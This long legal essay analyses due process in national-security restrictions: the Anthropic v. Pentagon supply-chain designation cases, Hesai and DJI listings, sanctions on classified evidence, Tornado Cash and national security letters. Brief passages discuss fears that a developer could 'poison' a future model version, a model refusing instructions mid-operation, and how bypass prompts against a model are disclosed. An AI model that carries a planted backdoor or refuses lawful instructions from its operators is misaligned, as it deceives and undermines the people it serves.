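Her point about the risk of error is much stronger. Michael's main fear was that Anthropic could switch Claude off or change it during an operation. Anthropic gave the court sworn evidence that it cannot reach a model once the Pentagon has installed it, cannot see the military's prompts, and can change behaviour only by supplying a new model, which the Pentagon tests first. The government did not contest this, and by the summer it said its true concern was that Anthropic might "poison" a future version, not real-time access. If an official had sent Anthropic the memorandum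 on 2 March, the government would have learned of the mistake within a day or two. This is a clear case in which a hearing would have improved the decision, whatever the outcome.

Lin also found that the Pentagon had skipped its own internal steps under section 3252:

- The risk assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating against the company, and not from the Under Secretary for Intelligence, as the regulations require.
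- Hegseth wrote that less intrusive measures were not available, but nothing in the record showed that anyone had considered one.
- He sent six identical letters to congressional committees, and none of them discussed the alternatives, as the statute demands.

The government called these mistakes harmless error, meaning procedural errors that courts excuse because they did not affect the outcome. Lin replied that courts in her circuit excuse an error only if it clearly had no bearing on the procedure or the result. Hegseth might have changed his mind with fuller information, and Congress might have asked questions.

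Lin also found that the stated reasons were probably a pretext. The government's entire rationale was the four-page memorandum, which Michael wrote after both social media posts. The government cited a case in which the Supreme Court had allowed an agency head to start with a preferred outcome, but officials in that case had spent six weeks reconsidering, while here they wrote the justification in one business day. Its reasons then changed during the lawsuit, and Michael's friendly email of 4 March seemed inconsistent with his finding two days earlier that the company was an unacceptable threat. Because the posts attacked Anthropic's "arrogance" and ideology, Lin concluded that the government had punished the company for its speech, which violated the First Amendment.

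The government conceded that the contractor ban had no statutory basis, but asked Judge Lin to assume that Hegseth could not have meant what he wrote. She refused because he was the head of the department, he had used the words "effective immediately", and the Pentagon could enforce the ban quietly by not renewing contracts. She rejected the ultra vires claim against the President, citing *Dalton* and noting that Anthropic had mentioned four procurement statutes only in passing. But Anthropic got much the same result under section 558(b) of the APA, which bars unauthorised sanctions. That claim succeeded against the orders of the Pentagon and eight other agencies that had cut the company off.

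Lin set the designation aside and issued a permanent injunction, leaving the Pentagon free to choose another supplier by lawful means. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal. The government's appeal of the March order was already on hold in the Ninth Circuit, at both sides' request, until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

### The D.C. Circuit's answer

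The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result in the same dispute in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), No. 26-1049, 192 F.4th 537, which concerned only the section 4713 designation. On 8 April the panel refused to suspend the designation. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, quotes the judges weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial management of military procurement during an active conflict. On 25 September Judge Katsas, who also wrote the Changji Esquel opinion on the Entity List, ruled for the government, joined by Judge Neomi Rao. Judge Karen Henderson dissented.

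Katsas relied on the broader definition in the 2018 law. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), he read it to cover any person who may manipulate a product to deny its function, whatever their motive. The test, he wrote, "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic's lack of a remote off-switch did not help its case, because the company shapes Claude's behaviour through training in every new version and the Pentagon will need new versions. This reasoning makes sense, since a commander whose software refuses an instruction mid-operation has the same problem whether the developer was malicious or principled. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" of constrained models shutting down and causing operations to fail.

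The definition now covers too many companies, because every developer trains its models to refuse some requests. Henderson argued that "manipulate" should be read in light of the words around it, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and so means intentional and deceptive subversion. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. She did not think Congress had aimed the law at a contractor that openly enforces its terms.

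Katsas also accepted that the Pentagon had no less intrusive option. He wrote that Hegseth had chosen "a clean break" over the delay and expense of examining every contractor's use of Claude. That argument is reasonable, but if Hegseth did not make it at the time, it is hard to reconcile with the *Chenery* rule against reasons supplied afterwards. Lin had found no discussion of alternatives in the section 3252 record, and both designations drew on Michael's memorandum.

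The majority rejected the constitutional claim over the missing notice, holding that the Pentagon's need to move quickly allowed it to hear Anthropic after the exclusion. On the statutory claim, Katsas did not need to decide whether the matter had been urgent, because he found any error harmless. The Pentagon had sent its supporting materials on 19 March, Anthropic had replied, and Hegseth had refused on 3 June to reconsider. Because Anthropic had "already mounted a failed challenge", he reasoned, it could not show that an earlier one would have helped.

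Katsas said he had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition in section 3252. The difference in definitions explains why a court can find a supply-chain risk under one statute and not the other, but it doesn't explain why the judges disagreed about the hearing, since both were considering the same company, Secretary and week in March.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. It argues in its petition that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, and that he skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required (quoted in Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*). Kevin Frazier, writing in Lawfare, thinks the majority relied on a dictionary where Congress's own words pointed to different threats (Frazier, 2026, *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En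 Banc*). Samuel Morse expects the full court to take the case, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). The court had not acted on the petition when Morse wrote on 20 November, and the section 4713 designation stands until it does.

### Why Hesai was owed notice and DJI was not

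The Pentagon lists Chinese military companies each year under section 1260H of a 2021 defence act, which does not require officials to notify a company before listing it. Hesai still won a right to notice under the Constitution, but Anthropic lost even though the statute in its case provided for notice.

DJI's lawyers based its due process claim on exclusion from its trade, not on the contract ban. They pointed to two large customers that had stopped buying and to state governments that had banned its drones. In *SZ DJI Technology Co. v. United States Department of Defense* (2026), Judge Garcia compared DJI with a dairy company from an earlier case. The dairy company did almost all its business with the government, and a finding that it lacked integrity had effectively shut it down, whereas DJI still sold drones worldwide. Most large AI developers would fail the same test because they have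 many customers outside government.

In *Hesai Technology Co. v. United States Department of Defense* (2026), the government objected that Hesai had not named any contract it wanted. Garcia answered that losing the right to compete was enough, but he left open what would happen if a company had disclaimed any interest in government work. A developer could therefore weaken its due process claim by saying that it doesn't care about federal contracts.

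In Hesai's case, the Pentagon argued that a company given warning might spin off assets or hide its ownership to obscure its ties to the Chinese state. This is a more specific reason for surprise than a general appeal to national security, and it is plausible for some companies. Garcia rejected it here because Hesai's shares trade publicly and the Pentagon had already listed it once. Hesai knew it was under suspicion, and the government could not explain how a second warning would give it more reason to hide.

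The government would find it even harder to make that argument about Anthropic, because it was acting against the company over a contract term that Anthropic had publicly defended for weeks. Hegseth had also warned the company of a designation three days before announcing it. In that warning, he told Anthropic what he might do, but not that his officials believed the company could access their systems.

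### Does the harmless-error ruling fit Hesai?

In Hesai's case, the Pentagon argued that any mistake was harmless because the company had not said what evidence it would have offered. Garcia refused to require Hesai to say this. He wrote that courts do not excuse an agency's complete failure to follow a required procedure if there is any uncertainty about its effect. He drew on the court's decisions about terrorist designations, in which judges had granted relief while admitting that the groups might have had nothing useful to say. Hesai had also lost the chance to answer the evidence against it, some of which was new. The Pentagon had withdrawn its first listing and immediately issued another with additional grounds.

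On 19 August, the day after that ruling, Anthropic's lawyers sent a new decision, presumably the same ruling, to the panel in their own case. The government replied a week later. One D.C. Circuit panel cannot overrule another, so Katsas and Rao had to find a difference between the cases.

Before the court ruled, Hesai never got an answer from the Pentagon on the evidence behind its second listing, so calling the error harmless would have been a guess. Anthropic saw the materials and replied to them, but the official who had made the decision refused to change it. Katsas could treat that refusal as proof that an earlier reply would have failed too.

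But Hegseth's refusal in June is weak evidence of how he would have answered a private letter in February explaining that Claude has no back door. By March he had told the public that his decision was final, by June his lawyers were defending it in two courts, and people defend decisions they have already made. In one of the terrorism cases that Garcia followed, the group had been able to submit evidence in its favour, but the court still found this inadequate because the group could not rebut the unclassified record before the decision became final. If a later refusal always cures a missing prior hearing, an agency can skip the hearing, hold one during the lawsuit, refuse, and keep its designation.

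The ruling on urgency is harder to reconcile with Hesai than the ruling on harmless error. Garcia required a "particularized" showing of how earlier notice would do damage. The Pentagon gave itself up to 180 days to remove Claude from its systems, and Hegseth said Anthropic would keep supplying it for as long as six months. If he had sent a formal notice on 24 February, when he first made the threat, the 30 days would have run out on 26 March, with most of the removal period still to come. The Pentagon can fairly reply that a phase-out has to be slow, while new purchases should stop at once because each one makes the software harder to remove. That would justify a 30-day freeze on new purchases, but it is a weaker justification for excluding the company completely before it had seen the case against it.

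For now, a lawyer can advise an official in Washington that a later hearing will probably be enough under section 4713 if it is a real hearing, with the documents and a written answer. That conclusion may not hold under the other statutes or survive a rehearing.

### What a company wins, and when

Even a company that wins on notice may stay on the list. The D.C. Circuit sent Hesai's listing back to the Pentagon but left it in force, a remedy called remand without vacatur. The court had done the same in its terrorism cases, out of caution about national security. The Pentagon had also listed Hesai again in June 2026, so cancelling the 2024 listing would have changed little. The new listing did not end the lawsuit, because the old one might still harm the company's reputation and the Pentagon might skip the hearing again. Garcia remarked that the Pentagon might already have done so.

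Lin cancelled Anthropic's section 3252 designation outright because the errors went beyond procedure. The company did not meet the definition, and no statute supported the contractor ban. A challenger who wants the restriction lifted therefore needs to argue about the statute or the evidence as well as the missing hearing.

| Restriction | When the company saw the reasons | First court relief | Judgment |
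|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: posts of 27 February 2026, then section 3252 | After it sued | 27 days | 181 days, for Anthropic |
| Anthropic: section 4713, 3 March 2026 | 16 days | None; the court refused a stay after 36 days | 206 days, for the government |
| Hesai: second listing, 15 October 2024 | After the decision | None before the appeal | 672 days, for Hesai, but still listed |
| DJI: January 2025 list | After the decision, with parts blacked out | None before the appeal | About 19 months, partly for DJI, but still listed |

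Anthropic got its injunction 17 days after it sued, which is quick for litigation. It was a large company with a well-documented record, the judge was willing to act before seeing the full file, and the president and a secretary had put their motives in writing. Most companies will have fewer of these advantages. Even 27 days is longer than the June order lasted, so for a restriction that short, only a hearing before the agency is likely to come in time.

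## Sanctions designations and classified evidence

Anthropic could answer the Pentagon's case against it because the government eventually filed its whole record in public. A hearing helps a company much less when officials rely on intelligence reports that the company may not read. Courts have faced this problem most often in cases about sanctions and terrorist listings, where the government freezes a party's money before a hearing and keeps part of its evidence classified. American courts now agree that the listed party should see the unclassified evidence, but they have done less to settle what it should get in place of the classified evidence.

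### From executive order to frozen account

Suppose US officials conclude that a foreign AI company is selling a hacking model to a ransomware gang. To sanction the company, they need an executive order in which the President has declared an emergency and described whom the Treasury may target. A 2015 order covers people abroad who carry out serious cyberattacks or materially support those attacks. The Supreme Court's 2026 tariff ruling did not affect this use of the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, since the Act lists blocking foreign property among its powers.

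The Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), the Treasury office that runs US sanctions, then writes an evidentiary memorandum. Its investigators match facts to the criteria in the order and attach their sources, which range from company registries and news articles to intercepted messages. Government lawyers review the draft and other departments comment on it, all without notifying the company.

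On the day of the designation, OFAC adds the company to a public list, and American banks and businesses must freeze its property and stop dealing with it. According to OFAC's *Specially Designated Nationals and Blocked Persons; Blocked Vessels*, the designation takes effect on actual notice or constructive notice (publication that the law treats as notice to everyone), whichever comes first. Since 2001 the Treasury has also had the power to freeze property while it is still investigating. Courts generally accept freezes imposed without warning.

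OFAC usually issues a press release with more detail than an Entity List notice, but the release is not the administrative record and may omit evidence that officials relied on. In June 2026 OFAC (2026) opened an online portal where a listed party can petition for removal or request a "courtesy document". OFAC's *Reconsideration Request Form* describes this document as a redacted list of the unclassified sources behind the decision. The list is useful if the sources are public, but it doesn't show what OFAC inferred from them. The law firm Curtis (2026) notes that a party can still make a freedom-of-information request for the wider evidence. If the party sues, the government has to file the administrative record with the classified and privileged parts redacted, and it sometimes adds an unclassified summary of those parts.

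Section 501.807 of the sanctions regulations (eCFR) governs delisting petitions. A designated company can argue that OFAC had an insufficient basis for the designation or that circumstances have changed, and it can propose remedies such as replacing its managers. OFAC can decline to meet the company but must give it a written decision, though the regulation sets no deadline. OFAC also asks for extensive information, including details of the company's shareholders, senior officers, subsidiaries and property, and warns that it may refuse an incomplete petition. A company whose petition is denied can apply again, but OFAC's *FAQ 1261* requires new arguments or evidence.

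A sanctioned company still has better legal protection than one that receives an export-control letter. The emergency powers act contains no exemption from the APA, so a court can review whether the designation was arbitrary and capricious. OFAC also has no direct counterpart to the is-informed letter, as the Harvard Law Review essay notes. But the government may submit classified evidence to the court *ex parte* and *in camera*, and the judge may uphold the designation because of documents the company has never seen.

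### The right to the unclassified file

The basic rule comes from *National Council of Resistance of Iran v. Department of State* (Sentelle, 2001). The State Department had designated the People's Mojahedin, an Iranian opposition group, as a foreign terrorist organisation in 1997, and in 1999 it added the National Council of Resistance of Iran as an alias of the same group. The 1996 statute it used gave neither group any right to notice or to comment on the record. The D.C. Circuit held that this violated due process.

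The government argued that foreign groups had no constitutional rights. But the Council had an office in the National Press Building in Washington and claimed a small bank account, which was enough to give it those rights. Because the Secretary of State had insisted that the two groups were one, the rights covered both. The government also argued that consulting other departments and notifying Congress reduced the risk of error. Sentelle replied that neither could substitute for telling the party concerned. Internal checks of the kind Deeks recommends may well improve a decision, but they don't satisfy due process.

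Sentelle's most useful step was to separate what a party must receive from when it must receive it. The need to protect intelligence sources justifies withholding the classified evidence, but it does not justify withholding the rest until after the designation. He sketched a short notice that would tell a group it was being considered for designation, attach the unclassified record, and invite a reply. He could not see how this would harm foreign policy, especially when the group was already on the list. He allowed officials to designate a group before notifying it if they could show a particular need to do so, and the D.C. Circuit held the Pentagon to that requirement in Hesai's case in 2026.

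The groups gained little for a long time. Sentelle left the designations in force while the State Department gave the groups a hearing. The department designated the Mojahedin again, and the D.C. Circuit (2003) found that it had now complied fully with the Constitution. When the group later asked the department to revoke the listing, the Secretary refused and notified it a day before publishing the decision. According to the D.C. Circuit's 2010 opinion, the group received the unclassified summary of her evidence only afterwards. The judges sent the case back again. In 2012 they set a deadline for a decision, and that September, fifteen years after the first listing, the department removed the group, citing its renunciation of violence and its cooperation in leaving a camp in Iraq. Access to the evidence probably had little to do with the outcome.

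*Ralls v CFIUS* (2014) extended the rule to companies. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal departments, reviews foreign purchases of American businesses. Ralls, an American company owned by two Chinese nationals, had bought four wind-farm projects in Oregon, one of them near a Navy base that trained drone pilots. CFIUS restricted work on the sites, and in September 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls to sell. Ralls had met officials, made a presentation and answered their questions, but nobody had shown it the evidence.

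Judge Henderson, who would dissent in Anthropic's case twelve years later, held that those meetings were not enough, because Ralls could not address concerns it had not seen or rebut facts it did not know. National security justified withholding only the classified material. An AI developer can likewise spend hours on the phone with officials, as Anthropic did on 12 June, and still not know which facts it has to disprove.

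The statute in *Ralls* barred courts from reviewing the President's decision, but the court still heard a constitutional challenge to the procedure leading up to it. Export-control law similarly closes off ordinary review, so the recipient of an is-informed letter could use *Ralls* to demand the unclassified evidence behind it. The recipient would need a property or liberty interest to protect. Ralls had one because it had already completed its purchase, and Wakeman (2014), in *Bringing More Due Process to CFIUS*, noted that this could encourage companies to close a deal before notifying the committee. An AI developer whose model is on the market has contracts and customers to lose, while one that consults the government before release may have a weaker claim. This could discourage developers from giving the government the early access it wants.

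*Ralls* may also help developers challenge restrictions that end before a court can review them. The CFIUS order had lasted only 57 days when the President's order replaced it, but the court agreed to review it because such orders always expire within about 90 days and Ralls intended to buy more wind farms. A developer that intends to release more models could make a similar argument. But an is-informed letter has no fixed term, so the government can argue that the next one might last long enough for a court to review.

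On remand, the trial judge ordered CFIUS to disclose its unclassified evidence, let Ralls reply in writing and then send the President an updated recommendation (*Judge Orders CFIUS to Disclose Unclassified Information to Ralls*). Ralls received 3,487 pages, and the government claimed executive privilege over parts of only two documents (Mondaq's *US government produces unclassified documents in litigation regarding CFIUS review*). The government had previously withheld all of this material on national security grounds, which is a good reason to be sceptical when an agency treats a whole file as too sensitive to share.

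The order to sell stayed in place. Martin (2015), in *CFIUS*, reports a settlement that let Ralls sell the development rights to an investor, Xieuxin Tang, whom fDi Intelligence describes as a buyer of Ralls's own choosing. The settlement let Ralls leave on easier terms, and the case gave later investors a right to see the unclassified evidence.

### A summary or a cleared lawyer

The D.C. Circuit has never required the government to provide a substitute for classified evidence. The Ninth Circuit, whose territory includes California, has gone further in a case brought by an Oregon charity linked to a Saudi foundation. The Treasury froze the charity's money in February 2004 during an investigation. It designated the charity as a supporter of terrorism that September and renewed the designation in 2008, after the charity had sued.

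In *Al Haramain Islamic Foundation v. United States Department of the Treasury* (2012), the Ninth Circuit accepted that the Treasury could use classified evidence but held that it had violated due process by giving inadequate notice of its reasons and doing nothing to reduce the unfairness of the secrecy. A party that doesn't know the accusation can't correct even a simple mistake of fact. The Treasury could have written an unclassified summary or let a lawyer with a security clearance read the documents, though the court acknowledged that in some cases neither measure would be safe. The court also held that the Treasury should have obtained a warrant before freezing the assets, which would matter to any American developer in the same position.

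The charity stayed on the list. In the conclusions reproduced in Georgetown Law's *al-Haramain Islamic Foundation v. Dep’t of Treasury*, the court found substantial evidence for two of the Treasury's three reasons. The judges had read the classified file and were confident that better notice would not have changed the result, much as Katsas concluded about Anthropic in 2026. The Department of Justice (2012) told the Speaker of the House that it would not ask the Supreme Court to hear the case, so the decision still binds federal courts in California, where several of the largest AI developers are based. Those developers therefore have a reason to sue there when the statute lets them choose where to sue.

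Cleared counsel is harder to obtain than a summary. In a 2013 case about the no-fly list, the Justice Department argued that the executive alone decides who may see classified information and that no judge can order it to clear an opposing lawyer. A cleared lawyer also can't repeat the secret parts to the client, and in an AI case the client's engineers are the ones who would spot a technical error. It may be better to clear an engineer. The Pentagon had granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance before the disputes of 2026, so a legal framework existed for showing classified material to people inside the company.

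### Kadi, Bank Mellat and special advocates

European judges have been less willing to uphold a listing on evidence that the listed person has never seen. In October 2001 a United Nations committee listed Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, as an associate of al-Qaeda, so the European Union froze his assets. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in his favour in 2008. It accepted that the EU could not warn him before the first freeze, because he could have moved the money. But nobody had told him the grounds afterwards, so he couldn't defend himself and the judges couldn't review the decision. The court gave the EU three months to put this right.

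The European Commission sent Kadi a short summary of the UN's reasons, received his comments and listed him again. In 2013 the Court of Justice ruled for him a second time. Under that judgment, the authority must support at least one of its reasons with evidence, and that reason must be specific enough for the person to answer. If the evidence is secret, the judges can read it and decide whether the secrecy is justified and whether disclosing a summary would be enough. If the authority won't show the evidence even to the judges, they decide without it. The EU had no evidence to produce, because the UN committee had given it only a summary of reasons. One allegation was too vague, and the EU had no evidence to counter Kadi's answers to the others.

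In March 2012 a federal court in Washington reviewed the Treasury's file on Kadi, including the classified part, and upheld his US designation, the opposite of the result in Europe. The UN removed him from its list that October after a review by its Ombudsperson, an independent official whose post the Security Council had created in 2009, partly under pressure from the European rulings. The Treasury removed him in 2014. Kadi won his European cases, but he spent eleven years on the UN list, and the second judgment came after the EU had already removed him from its own.

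A defender of the American approach could argue that European courts make a government choose between exposing an informant and releasing a dangerous person's money. Governments do face that choice when the evidence comes from a foreign intelligence service that forbids its use in court. But a weakness of the American approach is that a judge reading a file alone has only the government's explanation of it.

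Britain tries to solve this with a special advocate, a security-cleared barrister who reads the secret evidence and argues against the government for the excluded party in a closed hearing. After reading the evidence, the advocate normally can't speak to that party without permission. In a 2005 parole case, Lord Bingham, one of Britain's senior judges, described the result as "taking blind shots at a hidden target". An advocate may notice that a document contradicts itself, but only the excluded party can say that he was in another country that week. The special advocates themselves have told the government that closed proceedings are inherently unfair.

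British courts have partly fixed this by requiring a summary of the allegations. In 2009 the House of Lords ruled that a terrorism suspect under a control order, which restricts a person's movements and contacts, must be told enough of the allegations to give his special advocate useful instructions. An appeal court later applied the same standard to a claim by Bank Mellat, a large Iranian bank. Because the advocate can get the client's answers before the closed hearing, the summary and the advocate are much more valuable together than either is alone.

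Bank Mellat's main case also raises doubts about how useful the secrecy was. In October 2009 the British Treasury barred the country's financial firms from dealing with the bank, alleging links to Iran's nuclear programme. The UK Supreme Court struck down the ban in 2013. It found no good reason for singling out one Iranian bank when others posed a similar risk, and held that the Treasury should have heard the bank first because it would have been practical to do so. At the Treasury's insistence, the justices held a closed hearing, the first in the court's history, to read a secret part of a lower court's judgment. Lord Neuberger, the court's president, wrote that the hearing had been pointless because the secret part contained nothing that could have affected their reasoning. The bank sued for damages, and the government settled in 2019 on confidential terms. American companies usually can't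 get compensation for an unlawful restriction, so an early summary matters more to them.

### Sanctions on software

The Treasury has already tried to sanction a piece of software called Tornado Cash. It is a mixer, a program on the Ethereum blockchain that pools many people's cryptocurrency so that outsiders can't tell whose money is whose. In August 2022 OFAC designated it under the cyberattack order, saying criminals had laundered more than $7 billion through it, including money stolen by North Korean hackers. Six users sued with funding from the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase.

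The plaintiffs won without disputing any of that evidence. The emergency powers act lets the President block property in which a foreigner has an interest, but the core of Tornado Cash was code that nobody, including its developers, could change or switch off anymore. In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024), the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court in New Orleans, held that something nobody can own or control is not property, and that Congress would have to update the act to cover such code. OFAC removed Tornado Cash from the list in March 2025 and argued that the case was moot. The trial judge still ruled against the Treasury the following month, because nothing stopped it from reimposing the designation.

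An AI model on its developer's servers is much easier to sanction than Tornado Cash, because the developer owns the model and can exclude anyone from using it. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are more like Tornado Cash because the developer can't recall the copies. But the developer normally keeps copyright in the weights and licenses them, so a court could still treat them as property. Sanctions also require a foreign interest, so the Treasury could designate a Chinese developer much more easily than an American one, though the Oregon charity was designated despite being based in America.

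*Van Loon* mostly helps a party challenging the government's legal power. The court held that code no one can own is not property. Intelligence reports could not have changed that, so the judges did not need classified evidence. A company that wants a ruling based on public materials should look for this kind of argument first.

### Deciding without the secret file

The Supreme Court used no classified evidence when it upheld the 2024 law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, to sell the app or see it banned in the United States (*TikTok v. Garland*, January 2025). When TikTok sued, the government filed statements by intelligence officials with large parts blacked out and gave the judges the full versions, over TikTok's objection. The D.C. Circuit had also ruled for the government on the public record alone.

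The justices found the public evidence sufficient. TikTok had some 170 million American users and collected a great deal of data about them, which Chinese law could oblige ByteDance to hand over. Justice Gorsuch agreed with the result and wrote separately that he was pleased the Court had not considered evidence hidden from one side. The government won a major national security case without the Court relying on evidence the company couldn't read, which suggests that officials sometimes classify more than they need to in order to win.

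An agency can't rely too heavily on public evidence to defend a decision it based on classified evidence. TikTok was challenging an act of Congress, which a court can uphold on any adequate ground in the public record, but under the *Chenery* rule a court can uphold an agency's order only on the grounds the agency gave for it, as the Pentagon found in DJI's case. If Commerce restricted a model because of an intercepted message, its lawyers couldn't defend the order with a public benchmark score that nobody had considered. An official who wants to keep a source out of court should base the decision on the unclassified evidence from the start, if it is strong enough, and give that evidence as the reason in the written decision.

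### Summarising evidence about an AI system

American criminal courts have a workable test for when a summary can replace classified evidence. A judge can allow the substitution if the defendant keeps substantially the same ability to make a defence. By the same test, a summary given to a company under an emergency restriction should let it recognise and correct a factual mistake. The Pentagon's claim that Anthropic could switch Claude off during an operation passes easily, because the company could respond by describing how the military installs the model. A statement that Anthropic poses an unacceptable risk to the supply chain fails, because it contains no specific claim that the company could answer.

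Officials can easily summarise most evidence about a model's abilities by describing the kind of task, the number of attempts, the success rate, whether the safeguards were on, and how other models did. Other models' results were central to the argument over Fable 5, and disclosing them would not reveal a source. The test questions need more protection, because a developer could train a model on them and some would teach an attacker how to do something dangerous. An engineer with a security clearance could still look at a sample to check whether the test measures what officials think it does.

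Evidence of a bypass needs two versions. The developer should get the exact prompts and the model's replies, because it cannot reproduce or fix the flaw without them. Officials could give the public a rating on the draft severity scale that Anthropic and other companies began after the June order, and leave out the method. Both versions can usually omit the reporter's name, although the developer may guess it from the prompts.

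Intelligence about users is the hardest to disclose. In his opinion, Sentelle repeats an older warning that a document that looks harmless to a judge may reveal a great deal to a foreign counterintelligence officer about how the Americans got it. An exact date can identify an intercept, and a list of accounts can show which ones an agency is watching. Intelligence agencies already use a "tear line" to separate the full report from a less sensitive version that they can pass on. In that version, an agency might tell a developer that a group linked to a foreign military had used the model to find flaws in industrial software during the past month. The developer could then search its own logs, and might find either the accounts or evidence that the report was wrong. An intelligence officer should draft the less sensitive version, but a judge who has read the full report should check that it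 is a fair account.

| Evidence | The company | The public | The judge alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability test | Type of task, conditions, scores, results for other models | The same, in brief | Classified or dangerous test questions |
| Bypass | Exact prompts and replies | Effect and severity | The reporter's identity, if it is in dispute |
| Intelligence about users | Kind of group, kind of misuse, rough period | That officials suspect foreign misuse | Sources, methods and original reports |
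| Weakness in government systems | That part of the risk lies outside the model | Usually nothing until the repair | Which systems, and how the model got in |

Even the limited statement to the company in the last row could reveal too much if a foreign intelligence service might learn of it. A judge would then have to test the agency's claim without the company's help, which is hard because the claim is that this model can break into systems that rival models can't. A court can appoint its own cleared technical expert, who could at least ask the agency whether it ran the same exercise with another developer's model.

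## National security letters and orders that must be kept secret

Anthropic told the public about the June order on the night it arrived. A company that receives a national security letter usually can't do that, because the FBI attaches a nondisclosure order to most of these letters. The company can't tell anyone about the request, including the customer whose records the FBI wants. Judges and government auditors have examined the letters for about twenty years, and their findings are good evidence of how officials use a power when the people subject to it can't talk about it.

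### What a letter can demand

The main provision for national security letters is section 2709 of title 18, *Counterintelligence access to telephone toll and transactional records*. It applies to any "wire or electronic communication service provider", which usually means a telephone or internet company. The FBI can ask for a customer's name, address, length of service and billing records of calls, and it must identify a particular person or account. A senior official must certify in writing that the records are relevant to an investigation into international terrorism or foreign spying, and that any investigation of an American isn't based solely on activity the First Amendment protects. The heads of FBI field offices can sign these certificates, and no judge sees the letter before it goes out. Other statutes allow similar letters for bank records and credit reports.

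A national security letter can't demand the content of messages, so an AI developer could probably refuse to hand over a user's prompts and the model's replies. The FBI might still learn who holds the account. It is also unclear whether a chatbot counts as a communication service, since the user is exchanging messages with the company's own software. A developer can ask a federal court to set a request aside as unreasonable, oppressive or unlawful, and the FBI can't enforce a letter without going to court itself.

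### How the nondisclosure order works

To forbid a company from disclosing a national security letter, a senior FBI official must separately certify that disclosure may endanger national security, interfere with an investigation or diplomatic relations, or endanger someone's life or safety. The company can still tell its lawyer, the staff who need to find the records, and anyone else the FBI approves, but they must keep the secret too. Someone who knowingly breaks the order, intending to obstruct an investigation, can go to prison for up to five years.

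A company that wants to challenge a secrecy requirement can petition a court or notify the government that it wants a review. After a notification, the government has 30 days to apply for a court order under the U.S. Code's *Judicial review of requests for information*. Its application must include specific facts showing that disclosure may cause one of the four harms. The judge must uphold the requirement if there is "reason to believe" that disclosure may cause such harm. Courts read that phrase to mean a good reason and a reasonable likelihood of harm. If the government asks, the judge reads its evidence without the company present. The company must stay silent while the case is pending.

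Under procedures adopted in 2015, the FBI must review each order three years after the investigation began and again when the investigation closes, even if the company doesn't object. If none of the four harms is still likely enough to meet the statute's standard, the FBI must end the order and notify the company in writing. In a ten-year investigation, the procedures require no review between the third year and the close. An order kept in place at the closing review can last indefinitely unless the company objects.

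Companies can publish how many letters they have received, but only in ranges such as 0 to 99 or 0 to 499. The lowest range always starts at zero, so a small company can't disclose that it has received even one.

### From a permanent ban to a reviewable one

Under the original law, every recipient had to stay silent forever. In February 2004 the FBI sent a letter to a small internet provider in New York, whose president, Nicholas Merrill, sued as "John Doe." A trial judge, Victor Marrero, ruled for him that September. While the government was appealing, Congress amended the law to require a certificate that disclosure could cause harm and to let recipients go to court. But it also told judges to treat a senior official's certificate about national security or diplomacy as conclusive unless the official had acted in bad faith.

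The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court in New York, decided Merrill's case in *John Doe, Inc. v. Mukasey* (2008). Gregory Katsas, who later ruled against Changji Esquel and Anthropic as a judge, represented the government. The government compared Merrill to a grand jury witness, whom a court can order to keep quiet about the proceedings. It pointed out that the secrecy order had not stopped him from saying anything he already wanted to say, since he knew about the investigation only because the FBI had contacted him.

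The judges accepted some of this but found two faults in the law. It left the recipient to start the court case, and it required judges to accept an official's word. Georgetown Law's *John Doe, Inc. v. Mukasey* (2008) quotes their suggestion of a "reciprocal notice" procedure, in which the recipient would have perhaps 10 days to object, the government 30 days to go to court, and the court 60 days to decide. A company could then be free to speak, or have a judge's reasons why it must stay silent, in just over three months.

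When the case went back to Marrero, he ordered the government to give Merrill an unclassified summary and a redacted copy of its secret declaration. He still upheld the nondisclosure order in *Doe v. Holder* (2009).

Merrill could identify himself in 2010, but he couldn't reveal what the FBI had asked for until Marrero lifted the rest of the order in 2015. The request covered a customer's orders and shipping details for the previous 180 days, and anything else the company considered an "electronic communication transactional record". That phrase appears in the clause that obliges companies to comply but not in the clause listing what the FBI may request. Justice Department lawyers had concluded in 2008 that the list in the second clause was exhaustive. The FBI had dropped its request to Merrill in 2006, so for nine more years the order mainly hid how broadly the FBI had read the law.

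In the USA FREEDOM Act of 2015, Congress added the 30-day rule to the statute, removed the conclusive certificate, required the government to give courts specific facts, and told the Attorney General to write the review procedures.

Two companies that had received letters between 2011 and 2013, the phone company CREDO Mobile and the internet company Cloudflare, then challenged the new law in California. The trial judge upheld it but found the government's evidence too weak to keep CREDO silent about two of its letters. The government appealed that finding, then dropped the appeal. The Ninth Circuit ruled for the government on the rest in 2017 and reissued its opinion with small changes as *In re National Security Letter* (2022).

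The Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny, the hardest test for a restriction on speech to pass, because a nondisclosure order restricts speech about a particular subject. The court upheld the law, finding that its safeguards as a whole made it narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. It also read the law as requiring the FBI to consider each recipient separately, including how many customers it has. If a company has millions of customers and could disclose a single letter without causing harm, the FBI can't properly certify that disclosure would be harmful.

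While the appeal was pending, the FBI closed two of the investigations and let CREDO and Cloudflare disclose most of what the FBI had kept secret. The court cited this as evidence that the review procedures worked. It is only modest evidence, because the FBI carried out those reviews while a court was examining the procedures.

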